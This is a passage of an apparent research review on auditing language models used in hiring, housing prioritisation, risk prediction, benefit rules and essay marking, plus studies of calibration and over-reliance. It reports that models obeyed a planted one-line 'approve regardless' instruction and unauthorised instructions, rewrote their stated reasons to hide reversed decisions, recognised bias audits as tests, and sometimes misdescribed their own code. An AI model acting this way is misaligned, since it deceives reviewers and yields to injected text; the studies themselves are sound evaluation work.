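Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations of models and suggest that it came from changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. The trend is plausible, but it starts from a single model, and other audits do not fully match it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) set its test in Japan, and *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose between names in contrived sentences. An earlier experiment by An and colleagues, summarised by Roy and colleagues, found a penalty for Black men.

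| Audit | Models | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Several, in a 2025 publication | Score a résumé | Higher scores for women, lower for Black men |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 from 2024 to 2026 | Call back, yes or no | Nine favoured Black names, four showed no gap |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Five, including GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | Score a résumé | Women 0.16 points higher |
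| *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* | Several, in a 2026 publication | Choose a name | Female and stereotypically White names favoured |
| Castleman and colleagues | Nine from 2024 and 2025 | Pick one of two equal résumés | White men picked least, GPT-5 nearly even |
| Roy and colleagues | Four from 2025 and 2026 | Score from 0 to 100 | Significant differences only in Nemotron-3-Ultra |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five from 2026 | Rate, decide or rank | No difference that survived statistical correction |

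The audits' results conflict partly because some audits allow ties and others don't. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names, each suggesting a different race, and allowed equal ranks. The models tied the candidates every time, and did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. If an audit forbids ties, the model has to rank equal candidates, and a weak association with a name or the position in the list can then decide the order. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* is the extreme case, because the model had little information besides the names.

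Those ties don't prove that the models are unbiased, because the models could also recognize the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what a set of identical applications was for, the models answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore distributed the names among applications of differing quality, so no single request looked like an audit. With these applications, the models volunteered that answer only 2% of the time. Race still made no detectable difference to the hiring rankings, and a larger follow-up found that any penalty was less than about a twentieth of a place.

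Scores and decisions can also lead to different conclusions about bias. In the same study, Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They were shortlisted 0.2 percentage points less often, a gap not statistically distinguishable from zero. A slight difference in scores changes the decision only for applicants close to the threshold, so bias can appear in an audit of scores but not in an audit of shortlisting.

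An audit's result also depends on the comparison group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. Some models scored the named versions lower, whether the name was male or female, and others scored them higher. An auditor who compared only Black-named résumés with nameless ones could therefore report a racial penalty even if White-named résumés were marked down too.

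Auditors can create a difference by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to do worse by 0.32 points, but the Black names in that part of the test were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested the newest commercial models in any of these audits (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), along with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. One of the two researchers works at Amazon Web Services, and Google paid for the requests to Gemini. Their results suggest that names now affect these models less, on average, than they affected the employers in the field experiments. But they used only 12 base applications for hiring, and a name is a weak signal of race compared with a photograph or a dialect. Castleman and colleagues found larger differences when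 they signalled race through awards and memberships, but these were not perfectly matched. One Black candidate was president of an association of Black men in computer science, while his White counterpart chaired a "European Computer Science Society", and a model might prefer one organisation for reasons other than race.

An average can also hide large differences between individuals. Roy and colleagues found no significant effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. But in one case, GPT-OSS-120B first scored an engineer's résumé 85 under both the name Pooja Nadar and the name Pooja Duraisamy, then scored it 55 for Nadar and 78 for Duraisamy after the researchers removed two qualifications. They picked this example out afterwards, so the gap may reflect random variation and not caste, but either could make an applicant miss a threshold.

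Removing names doesn't guarantee equal results. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 on about 10,000 real applications without names or other personal details. GPT-4o gave passing scores to 76.6% of Asian applicants, 68.5% of White applicants, 65.9% of Black applicants and 59.3% of Native American applicants. The Native American rate is 0.77 times the Asian rate, below the four-fifths level that US regulators treat as a warning of adverse impact, though the margin of error extends above that level. Because the applicants had different résumés, the gaps could reflect bias, differences in qualifications or both. A name-substitution audit keeps qualifications the same, so it measures only the effect of the name.

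The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report that its own product was more accurate and fairer than all nine models. On their main measure, the product ranked a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, against 77% for the best general model. They counted applicants as successful if an employer had moved them forward, so the test measures agreement with past recruiters. If those recruiters had seen the product's score when they chose, the comparison would favour the product.

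### Stated reasons and actual decisions

A recruiter who checks for these errors by reading the model's explanation can be misled. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. In the paper's example, a model has to say who is more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man with high intelligence and compassion or a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and has excellent problem-solving skills. The model assigns a 74% probability to the woman. If it mentions only her problem-solving, the recruiter can't tell whether age or sex played a part. A tester could find out by swapping the ages or the sexes and asking again.

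Roy and colleagues checked for a more visible fault, where a model's stated reasons conflict with the résumé or the decision. They found that models sometimes followed instructions from people who had no authority to change a decision. The stated reasons developed a new problem in all 93 cases where such an instruction reversed the decision, but rarely where it failed to. In one reversal, the model changed its assessment of an unchanged résumé from "not met" to "met" along with the decision, so a reviewer who read only the record would have seen nothing wrong.

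According to the study's summary, decisions and justifications "often diverge", but nearly all the problems the researchers counted followed successful interference. The count excludes faults that existed before the interference, so it doesn't measure how often a model's reasons are wrong in everyday use. MiniMax-M3's checklists missed about three quarters of the removed qualifications, which suggests that such faults may be common in some models.

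### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If models from different vendors made unrelated errors, an applicant whom one employer's model misjudged would have a fair chance with the next employer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the errors of 20 models, mostly from 2024, are related. Each model scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's score and their own rating as the model's error.

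The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was higher between more accurate models. Part of it may come from measuring errors against human ratings. If a rater marks a good résumé too low, every model that scores it correctly will seem to make the same error.

General knowledge questions avoid most of this difficulty because they have an answer key. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The models therefore shared errors more often than chance would produce, but answering knowledge questions is a rather different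 task from judging résumés.

The researchers simulated 20 employers with the same job description, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview from any of them. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants left out may have been unsuited to the job.

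Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring for a fixed number of vacancies, the case that matters most in the debate over monoculture. Employers did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of models chosen at random. In this simulation, accuracy helped employers more than variety did. When all employers shared a model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the people ranked highest could choose among several offers. But sending 30 applications instead of one only roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with about a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. Meta and Amazon helped fund the study, and both companies' models were among the 20 tested.

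Whether models can abstain also affects how often their errors coincide. Castleman and colleagues found that errors coincided less often than chance would predict when models could abstain. When Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick a candidate, their errors coincided more often than chance would predict. Employers who buy from different vendors but require a definite answer may therefore get decisions that are less independent than they expect.

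## Controlled tests of models that allocate benefits and mark student work

The paired-résumé tests had built-in right answers, but questions such as how urgently a family needs housing or what mark an essay deserves do not. Tests in these fields therefore mostly compare a model's decisions with those of a caseworker, an official scoring tool or a human marker, any of which may also be wrong.

### Ranking households for housing

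More than a thousand North American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people should get scarce housing first. It asks about health, housing history and social support, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. Caseworkers see the score but can depart from it. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used 1,584 real assessments from St. Louis to test whether language models could rank households from the same kind of answers.

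The answers were confidential, so the researchers used two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. They showed a model two households at a time and asked which should have priority for transitional housing, which offers a longer stay than a shelter and support from a caseworker. After doing this for about 40% of all possible pairs, they combined the choices into a full ranking. Then they repeated the procedure with the same model.

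The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two lists are in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Llama against VI-SPDAT (two runs) | DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
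| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A household near the top of a model's first list could easily be halfway down its second. Some of this variation may come from the method if each run used a different 40% of the pairs, though in theory that many comparisons should give a stable ranking. The results also differed by model, as Llama's lists correlated slightly negatively with the official score and DeepSeek's slightly positively. Neither model's lists came close to matching the rankings from a medical frailty score, a second tool used in St. Louis.

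Critics consider the VI-SPDAT biased against some groups and too simple for complex needs, so a model that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings with the help that households actually received. Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT ranked a person who got intensive housing help above one who did not 69% of the time, compared with about 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. Chance would give 50%. For families and young people, no ranking exceeded 57%, including those from the official tools. These decisions are also a poor benchmark, because who gets a place depends heavily on which homes are free at the time.

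The study shows that these two models were unstable, but it doesn't report how often two caseworkers would agree about the same households, so we can't tell whether staff are any steadier. An agency could also run much better models on its own machines today.

In a second test, eight larger models, including GPT-4, chose between households in ten published pairs. Each model usually made the same choice when the researchers repeated a pair, but it followed no clear principle from one pair to the next. When the researchers showed only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, without specifying which to prioritise, seven of the eight models consistently favoured the household with the lower risk. US homelessness services instead put the most vulnerable first.

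GPT-4 at first declined to choose, answering that it was not qualified, and the researchers asked again until it chose. An operator whose software requires an answer might well do the same and lose a useful warning.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

An agency might instead ask a language model to write the code for a conventional risk predictor and then run that predictor on every case. A mistake in the design would affect all of them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests for one such mistake, which arises because past decisions changed the outcomes in the agency's records.

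Suppose a child-welfare hotline must decide which reports to investigate. Families whose cases it investigates may get help, and the agency records whether anyone reports the family again within six months. In this invented example, there are two groups of families:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New report if the family gets help | 10% | 55% |
| New report if it gets no help | 50% | 60% |
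| Share that got help in the past | 80% | 80% |
| New reports in the agency's records | 18% | 56% |
| Reduction due to help | 40 points | 5 points |

A predictor that learns from all the records will give group A an 18% risk of another report, because most of those families got help and it worked. A hotline worker who trusts this figure may close these families' cases, and half of the families will then be reported again. The worker needs to know the risk if the agency does nothing, which is 50%.

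The usual remedy is to train the predictor only on families that got no help. This works if the recorded information accounts for which families got help. Lenders need a similar assumption when they estimate how rejected borrowers would have repaid.

Even the corrected predictor doesn't show whom the agency should help. It ranks group B first because that group's risk without help is 60%, compared with 50% for group A, although help benefits group A eight times as much. Zhang and Coston tested only whether models predicted the risk without help, so a model could pass their test and still direct help to families who gain little from it.

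They gave each model a description of the task, a list of the data fields and ten example rows, and asked for code. The first six models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers later added five newer ones, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Without further guidance, the code aimed at the right outcome this often:

| Setting | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
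|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0 of 169 | 34 of 150 |
| Healthcare | 0 of 180 | 3 of 150 |
| Employment | 36 of 180 | 117 of 150 |

Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of the 34 correct child-welfare answers. The employment data come from a job-training programme that researchers have long used to study this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models were trained on that research. If so, the employment result (117) is weaker evidence of how a model would handle an agency's own records than the other two results (34 and 3).

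The newer models got 1,345 of 1,350 answers right across the three settings when given only a plain description of how the decisions affect outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions. The earlier models were right only about half the time with the shortest such description. When the researchers spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, both sets of models were right at least 99% of the time. These explanations are easy to add, but an operator who believes the model already takes the prediction's purpose into account has no reason to add them.

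In 86 of the 150 child-welfare answers without guidance, the newer models mentioned the problem but did not fix it in the code, so someone who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning. Of those 86 answers, 63 stated that the predictions did not show the risk without help. The earlier models could be more misleading. Even with a plain description of the setting, about 8% of their answers claimed to predict the intended outcome when the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed it.

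### Hardship stories and fixed rules

Models may do better than people at decisions that should follow a rule, however moving the applicant's story. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested this with eight models on nine invented cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency care. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680. One version adds a vivid account of danger and insecure housing, another adds an equally long but irrelevant passage, such as one about a botanical garden, and a third raises the credit score to 700. The correct decision is to deny the first two and approve the third.

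Across all nine cases, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Removing the instruction to ignore the story made little difference. Chun and Elkins cite earlier experiments on people, including a review of 48 studies in which jurors were still swayed by evidence they had been told to disregard. They estimate that the human effect is roughly 100 times the models', but this ratio is unreliable because nobody gave these nine cases to people and the models' effect is so close to zero. It is still quite believable that emotional stories sway people more than they sway the models, so an agency that assumes its staff are better at setting stories aside may be wrong.

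A model could also pass this test by never changing its decision, so the researchers included versions where a decisive fact changed. The models then gave the correct new decision 82% of the time. They were right at least 97% of the time in the financial and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two grade appeals that depended on a student's documents. Ordinary software can check perfectly whether 672 is less than 680, so an agency is more likely to want a language model for assessing documents, where these models did worse.

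The stories had a bigger effect in some of the additional tests. In a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", a story raised approvals by 8 points, though this could be due to chance. In five immigration cases, the average effect was 0.8 points, but for Llama 3 8B it was 6.1 points.

Chun and Elkins deliberately kept relevant facts out of the stories, but real claimants include them. A woman who writes that her husband has left and taken the car is describing her distress and also reporting a change in household income. A model that dismissed her letter as emotional would miss a fact the rules require it to consider.

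This test and the one in St. Louis gave such different results partly because the loan cases came with explicit rules, while the housing prompt left the models to decide what should count as a priority.

### How researchers measure agreement between markers

To test automated marking, researchers usually compare a model's marks with human marks on the same essays. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, did this with 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for people with other first languages. He used Gemma 3 27B, a model with downloadable weights, after training it further on 480 essays with human marks. Human raters had sorted the essays into three bands:

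| Human band | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 | 562 | 2 | 1,330 |
| Medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 | 6,568 |
| High | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 | 4,202 |
| Total | 1,034 | 7,275 | 3,791 | 12,100 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays to which both markers gave the same band. Here they agreed on 766 + 5,579 + 3,068 = 9,413 essays, or 78%. This measure can make a poor marker look better than it is, because a program that called every essay "medium" would reach 54%. It also counts small and large errors equally.

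Quadratic weighted kappa corrects both faults. Each disagreement gets a penalty equal to the square of its distance, so an essay that is one band off costs 1 and an essay that is two bands off costs 4. The total is then compared with the penalty that would arise by chance if the model gave out the same number of each band at random:

kappa = 1 − (actual penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

In the table, 2,685 essays are one band off and 2 are two bands off, so the penalty is 2,685 + 8 = 2,693. Random marking would give a penalty of about 9,048. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2,693 ÷ 9,048, or 0.70. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the program that calls everything "medium" would get 0. A common minimum for using automated marking in practice is 0.70.

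Kappa doesn't show whether a marker is too generous or too harsh. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) therefore calls a model well aligned with human markers only if its average mark is also close to theirs. A model with the right average can still mark weak essays too generously and strong ones too harshly.

### Models compared with pairs of human markers

Human markers disagree with each other, so a fair test compares a model's agreement with a human marker to the agreement between two human markers. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 22 models mark essays by US students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. The models got the official marking guide but no sample essays. Agreement between two human markers on this collection, measured by kappa, is about 0.745.

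Eighteen models with downloadable weights marked 1,000 essays. Their kappas, which measure agreement with the human marks, ranged from 0.27 to 0.60, and they matched the human mark exactly only 36% to 49% of the time. Four commercial models marked 50 essays each. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a kappa of 0.748, level with a second human, but with so few essays its true figure could be from 0.59 to 0.85. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), an earlier review of 65 studies, found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97, so an operator can't assume that a good result for one model and task will carry over to another.

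All 18 models bunched their marks near the middle. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human markers gave 85% of essays those marks. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that humans marked 6, and about 2.2 to essays that humans marked 1. A typical model agreed with the human mark on only 3% of the essays that humans had marked 5 or 6. A school that used such a model and awarded a prize for a 5 would give out almost none. Kimi K2.6's average mark was within 0.01 of the human average, but it also bunched its marks near the middle.

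When Rangel and Davalos took the median mark from the three best models, kappa was 0.59, no better than for the best model alone. At least two thirds of the models misjudged the same 36 essays by two marks or more, so a second language model is a weak check on the first.

The human marks are also flawed, because they rise steeply with essay length. The researchers used 100 human-marked essays to work out a rule for converting word count into a mark, and this rule agreed with the human marks better than any of the 18 models did, with a kappa of 0.69. Length affected the models' marks much less, which may make them closer to what the marking guide requires. A model gets a higher kappa by copying human habits, including bad ones, so a school that rejects a model for low agreement could be rejecting the better marker.

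*Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, a January 2026 EdWorkingPaper by Rubin and Grissom, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on marking short answers about hiring teachers. The answers were written by school staff in Tennessee who hoped to become principals. One question asked them to choose between a strict teacher with excellent results and a popular one with weaker results. The models marked each answer ten times, using the same criteria as trained human markers.

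The researchers used the intraclass correlation, which suits averages of several marks, instead of kappa. Like kappa, it equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The table gives the best result on each task.

| Study and task | Measure | Best model with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangel and Davalos, 1,000 essays | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.745 |
| Rangel and Davalos, 50 essays | Kappa | 0.748 | 0.745 |
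| Rubin and Grissom, strength of reasoning | Intraclass correlation | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Rubin and Grissom, which teacher the writer preferred | Intraclass correlation | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Rubin and Grissom, what the writer cared about in hiring | Intraclass correlation | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Models did best where the answer was more or less stated in the text and fell slightly short where the marker had to judge an argument. They also gave higher marks for reasoning than human markers did, averaging 3.1 to 3.4 out of 5 compared with 2.9. The comparison probably favours the models somewhat, because it compares the average of ten model marks with the average human mark, and averages tend to agree more closely than single marks do. A school that runs the model once per answer would likely see less agreement with human markers.

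Rubin and Grissom also had the models rate their confidence in each mark. About nine in ten of these ratings were between 0.6 and 1.0, so they were little help in telling reliable marks from doubtful ones. Rubin and Grissom prefer to run the model several times and have a person check the answers whose marks vary most, though this still misses any error the model makes every time.

### Differences between groups of writers

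A model can agree well with human markers overall and still treat some groups differently. In the TOEFL study, the model gave a low rating to 66% of the essays by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers that humans had rated low, but to only 48% of those by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. It rated nearly all the others medium. Of the essays that humans had rated high, the model gave a high rating to 86% of those by German speakers and only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. If a college used the model and required a high rating, it would fail almost half of the Japanese speakers whom human raters would have passed.

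Gayed considers two explanations. The bands are broad, so German speakers in the high band may have written better essays than Japanese speakers in the same band. Or the model may penalise mistakes or ways of organising an argument that are typical of speakers of some first languages. The public data contain only the final bands, without the raters' finer marks, so the study can't determine which explanation is right or how well two human raters agreed.

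The 480 training essays do not seem to have caused the difference in marks. They included similar numbers by Korean speakers (56) and Spanish speakers (52), yet the model marked Korean speakers lower than average for their band and Spanish speakers higher.

Rubin and Grissom found no significant difference by race or sex beyond any already present in the human marks. But their test used only 141 written answers and 93 interviews, and 87% of the participants in the wider sample were White, so they could have missed a modest difference. Removing names from the work would not rule out bias, since a student's style can reveal their background, as *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

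### Incomplete files, local rules and people who adapt

Most of these tests use complete, tidy text, but real files often have gaps. The model's score was two bands away from the human rating for only 2 of the 12,100 TOEFL essays, and both essays break off in the middle of a sentence. The human raters may have seen a fuller version or marked the work down as unfinished. The model gave the fragments 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5. Gayed had trained it to return only a number, so its output could not show that text was missing.

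Blank answers also affected the housing rankings. When a single adult had not said where they were living, Llama's ranking shifted slightly in one direction on the first run and in the opposite direction on the second.

Local rules are less of a problem when they can be written as numbers. Chun and Elkins gave three models unusual thresholds, such as a minimum credit score of 723, and the models made no mistakes. Unwritten standards are harder for models to apply. In the essay study, the typical model's kappa ranged from 0.38 for essays on driverless cars to 0.58 for essays on car-free cities, so a school that tests a model on one assignment can't be sure how well it will mark the next. Rangel and Davalos suggest having teachers mark a few dozen essays on each topic to adjust the model to local standards. In their tests, 25 essays were enough to raise kappa to 0.72 when the researchers combined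 three models' marks with essay length.

That adjustment would also give students a reason to pad their essays. One of the fitted formulas gave a final mark of 4 to a 610-word essay that all three models had marked 3. If the student added about 210 words and the models still marked it 3, the formula would raise the final mark to 5. For this reason, the researchers recommend against using length in consequential decisions.

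Benefit claimants could adapt as well. When Chun and Elkins had another language model write more persuasive hardship stories, approvals rose by only 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. But when they inserted a one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules, seven of the eight models complied and approvals rose by 51 points. Tests on old files can't measure how often people would try these tactics, because the writers didn't know that a language model would read their work (the TOEFL essays, for example, date from 2006 and 2007).

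## Experiments and surveys on what people believe about a model's reliability

The controlled tests measured how well models perform. To find out whether people misjudge that performance, a researcher has to ask them how likely an answer is to be right and then check whether it was.

### Readers' confidence compared with accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 adults in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, the probability it assigned internally to each answer, which users don't normally see.

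They compared confidence with accuracy in two ways. For the calibration error, they grouped answers that had received similar confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × gap in that group)

Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 36 of them (60%) are. The reader gives another 40 answers a 60% chance, and 20 (50%) are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 points.

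A reader can have a low calibration error and still be unable to spot mistakes. If a model is right 70% of the time, someone who puts 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

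| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error (points) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model's own | 10.4 | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | Readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | Readers, matched wording | 15.0 | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | Model's own | 15.4 | 75% |
| PaLM 2 | Readers, ordinary explanations | 29.1 | 60% |
| PaLM 2 | Readers, matched wording | 22.5 | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Model's own | 14.1 | 78% |
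| GPT-4o mini | Readers, ordinary explanations | 16.5 | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | Readers, matched wording | 11.1 | 69% |

On the exam questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the model. On the trivia questions, their calibration error was only slightly larger than the model's. But with all three models, readers who saw ordinary explanations were not much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

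The choice of questions may exaggerate how much readers overestimated the models. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader with an accurate idea of its usual performance would have looked overconfident. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got 51% of the full set of exam questions right and 50% of the selected ones. Readers' calibration error was largest with that model.

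Most participants knew little about the exam topics, and those who rated their own knowledge higher were no better at judging the model's reliability. A caseworker with a claimant's file open has more information than the participants had, but a recruiter who reads only the model's summary of an application is in much the same position as they were.

### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

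In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations, from a bare answer of about nine words to a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5. Readers had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference that could easily be chance. An agency that asks a model to justify every denial at length to make review easier may therefore make its reviewers more confident without helping them spot errors.

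The researchers also had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers adjusted their confidence accordingly, so doubtful wording can help if it appears on doubtful answers. To estimate how much it helps, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's own confidence (the "matched wording" rows in the table).

That improvement comes from a simulation, since no participant saw a whole set of answers with matched wording. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" to give good results on the same data. But the gain doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 20.3 points and discrimination was 65%, still better than with ordinary explanations.

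Wording that expresses doubt may not reduce users' reliance equally in every language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports an experiment with 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, who were tested in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's…", but not the answer, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. Separately, the researchers measured how often models' confidently worded answers to exam questions were wrong.

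| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident opening | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confident GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Confident Llama 3.1 8B answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often people would rely on a confidently worded answer that is wrong. The estimate for GPT-4o is 7% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and 12% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but the same bilingual people were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. An agency that serves people in several languages, or employs reviewers who work in them, can't assume that a translated "I think" will have the same effect.

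The study's results support its title's claim of over-reliance only for some models. GPT-4o's confident answers in English were right 89% of the time, but people relied on confident openings only 66% of the time. That is too little reliance, assuming that GPT-4o does as well on geography as on exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B's confident answers in German were right only 23% of the time, so relying on 62% of them would be serious over-reliance. The participants could not have adjusted for this difference because they did not know which model they were dealing with.

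### How well models judge their own answers

An operator can pass on a model's confidence to reviewers only if that confidence is roughly right. Many operators would get it by asking the model for a percentage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such percentages are in a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

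That average hides errors in both directions. In one task, the researchers gave the model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the person's age at death. They also asked it to estimate the chance that its guess would fall within a given number of years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. For a guess within 1 year, the models estimated a 34% chance of success, but the real chance was about 10%. For a guess within 20 years, they estimated 81%, and the real chance was 92%. A user who relied on these percentages would trust the difficult guesses too much and the easy ones too little.

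Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on this task. Five such models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% success rate. The six others averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% success rate. An operator who uses a current reasoning model may see less overconfidence than the overall average suggests, though predicting lifespans is an unusual task.

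A model that is well calibrated on one form of question may not be on another. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked GPT-4o obscure factual questions. It got 35% right, with a calibration error of 45 points. When it could choose between the right answer and three false ones, it got 73% right and the error fell to about 4 points. In the paper's opening example, a model names Geoffrey Hinton, with 93% confidence, as the winner of a 2010 engineering award that went to Michio Sugeno.

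Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task before attempting it. All the models overestimated their success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would fail, although Claude models improved. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

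The way an operator asks for a confidence rating can inflate it too. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the same answer either as something the model had written or as something the user had written. Six models with downloadable weights gave higher confidence to answers labelled as their own:

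| How the researchers measured confidence | Six models, average increase | GPT-5.2, increase |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| A stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The models separately rated their confidence in each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, when they presented the options as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they presented them as the user's.

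Most of those options were wrong answers that the researchers had attributed to the model, and it might never have chosen them itself. The effect also varied a lot. On school maths problems, it was over 10 points for some models and close to zero for Qwen3 30B. An operator that wants a confidence rating can easily remedy this by sending the answer back in a new request as if somebody else had written it, instead of asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation.

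Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant that follows instructions. On exam questions, this training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but added 13.1 points to the calibration error. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may happen because developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. If so, some of the features that make an answer seem reliable are there because people liked them, whether or not the answer is likely to be right.

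Even a well-calibrated model may be unable to single out its mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published tests of how well models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones on factual questions, and finds typical scores between 70% and 85%. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers. This limits what an operator can gain by sending low-confidence cases to a person.

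### Judging a model by a few answers

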